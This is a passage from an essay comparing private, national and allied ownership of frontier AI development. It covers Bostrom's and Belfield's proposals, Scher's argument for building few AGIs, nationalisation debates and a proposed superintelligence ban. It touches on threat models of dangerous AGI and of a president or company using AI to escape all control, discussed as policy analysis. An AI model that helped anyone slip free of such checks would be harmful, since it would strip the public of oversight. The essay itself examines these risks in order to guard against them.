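He usually replies by asking what the realistic alternative is. A Manhattan Project would give foreigners no shares and probably more reason to race. That's a good answer on inequality and racing, but a weaker one on the speed of regulation, because a government that runs a project can give it orders directly.

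Some of his protections against seizure would also make theft easier. He suggests that a company could keep data centres and even model weights abroad, so that its home government couldn't take everything. Each foreign copy of the weights would give thieves another target, and the host country's intelligence service might try to steal it. A company that had to meet SL4 or SL5 would probably have to give up this protection.

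Bostrom shows how private ownership could work but doesn't take a side on whether there should be one company or several. Competition might bring cheaper and better products, but a developer with a rival close behind would find it harder to pause when its models became dangerous.

### Belfield's four institutions

Bostrom leaves most international rules for later. Belfield makes them central, and proposes four institutions that countries could build one after another:

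1. Each country regulates its own large training runs.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks that national rules are adequate and that countries enforce them.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, denies the most advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency hasn't certified.
4. The United States, its allies and private companies carry out frontier training together.

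The third gives countries a reason to accept the second. A country that wants advanced chips has to regulate its developers properly, and exporters could enforce this because so few companies make the chips. Belfield points out that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials, where each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The scheme assumes that the best models will continue to need enormous numbers of advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less compelling if better methods reduced this need or if developers could spread training across many small sites. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which is a serious problem if AGI arrives sooner.

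For the fourth institution, he ranks three kinds of project, with 1 as the best.

| | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

He ranks a national project first for security and last for preventing misuse by its owner. This is the same trade-off that Forethought identifies, though he reaches it by a different approach. The rankings are his own judgements, and they don't show how large the gaps between the options are.

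The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria and last on feasibility. Belfield compares it with the F-35 fighter, which several allies helped to fund and which became notorious for delays and extra costs. He expects the American government to make the final decisions, mainly consulting allies and companies. The allies' real power would be the ability to leave, which could matter because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply important parts of the chip industry. It would matter less if they depended on the United States for their defence and were afraid to leave.

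Countries could adopt Belfield's domestic rules and international agency without the joint project. These two institutions would work just as well with several regulated companies, and would let foreign inspectors check that American rules weren't merely a cover for a national advantage.

### The case for a government project

The best argument for central control that I know of is Scher's. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some dangerous balls. He thinks a dangerous AGI would do more harm than a safe one could prevent, because it's easier to destroy humanity than to protect it. The world should therefore build as few AGIs as possible, inspect each one carefully, and use the safe ones for research that makes the next one less risky. Competing companies have no way to decide jointly when to stop building them. If each of four AGIs had an independent 5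 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous AGI would again be 18.5 percent.

This argument doesn't depend on theft, since even four perfectly secured companies would be drawing from the urn. It explains why Scher isn't satisfied with ordinary regulation and thinks that rules strict enough to work would amount to centralisation anyway.

A Forethought author replied that a single responsible company might find a way to make AI safe, which everyone else could then copy. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. Scher doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors. A law could require them to share safety methods, but these can be hard to separate from the methods that make models more capable.

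The number of draws also depends on how many models each organisation trains. One project that built ten AGIs would draw more often than four companies that built two each. Scher's argument therefore strongly supports giving someone the power to approve or stop the most dangerous training runs. It supports government ownership of the laboratories less strongly, because a regulator could also have that power.

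The case for public ownership usually rests on other grounds. Ackerman objects to the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in Anthropic's draft bill, which he treats as permission to harm fewer people. This is a misreading, because the threshold is for emergency action and other laws would still apply below it. But he has a reasonable underlying complaint that a company with a great deal to gain is helping to decide how much risk the public should bear.

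*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that if investors give up on the two companies, the government should take them over and turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose much of their value within months, when newer ones appear, so companies have little time to earn their money back.

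This would deal with one of Belfield's main objections to nationalisation. He thought buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. A failed company would be cheap to buy. But taxpayers would then have to pay for a new generation of models every few months, and the plan works only if the companies fail.

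Ideology may be less of an obstacle than Belfield expected in 2024. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans who used to call Democrats socialists and now support government stakes in private companies. Holding a minority stake, however, involves far less control than running a laboratory. *Soft Nationalization* argues that a full takeover is unlikely because the industry has more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of people. It predicts that the government will gradually increase its control by other means, and the interventions of June 2026 fit that prediction well.

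### Who would check the president?

The main objection to a government project is that the president, who already controls the armed forces and the police, would also control the best AI. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn about it until President Roosevelt died. An AGI project would have similar reasons for secrecy, and the AGI could take over some of the work of officials who might otherwise object.

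According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Department of War threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026 to get it to change its terms of service. The act lets the government give its own orders priority over a company's other work, and it is unclear how it could have applied. The department ended up designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

That episode supports both sides. Anthropic's ability to refuse was a check on the government, and a national laboratory would have had no separate terms of service to defend. But the threat suggests that the company's half of Bostrom's dual veto is fragile. Companies would need clear legal limits on emergency powers and a quick way to challenge their use in court.

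One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought a central project would be a particularly bad idea under President Trump, because he would appoint someone who didn't understand or care about the dangers. That prediction drew some disagreement and concerns only one administration. But a project would outlast the president who created it, so its design has to be safe under a leader its supporters distrust. Starting one under an administration that withholds all 30 of its records on a voluntary testing framework does not look promising.

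A government could reduce the danger by giving courts, opposition legislators and independent inspectors access from the start. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the status quo does. Forethought suggests that a central project could be limited to pre-training and safety tests, and required to share models close to its best with several private companies. This would keep much of the security benefit while letting other organisations see what the models can do.

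For now, two or three companies under a demanding minimum standard seem safer than one government project, provided that a regulator can stop their most dangerous training runs. Thieves would probably steal weights less often from a single project. But a thief's advantage may last only until an open-weight model matches the stolen one, whereas a president or company that used AI to escape all control might be impossible to remove. That judgement would change if a serious trial showed that the state could secure only one site, or if one company got so far ahead that its rivals could no longer check its power.

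### Rejecting both owners

Someone who trusts neither companies nor governments with superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly everything) can argue that nobody should build it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

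A ban avoids the choice between a powerful company and a powerful president. It appeals most to people who find Scher's urn convincing and think the share of dangerous balls is high. Its main weakness is that an American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory. To make a ban work worldwide, Sanders and Casar would need something like Belfield's international agency and chip agreement. They would still need strong security for models companies have already trained, because a developer in a country without a ban could build on stolen weights.
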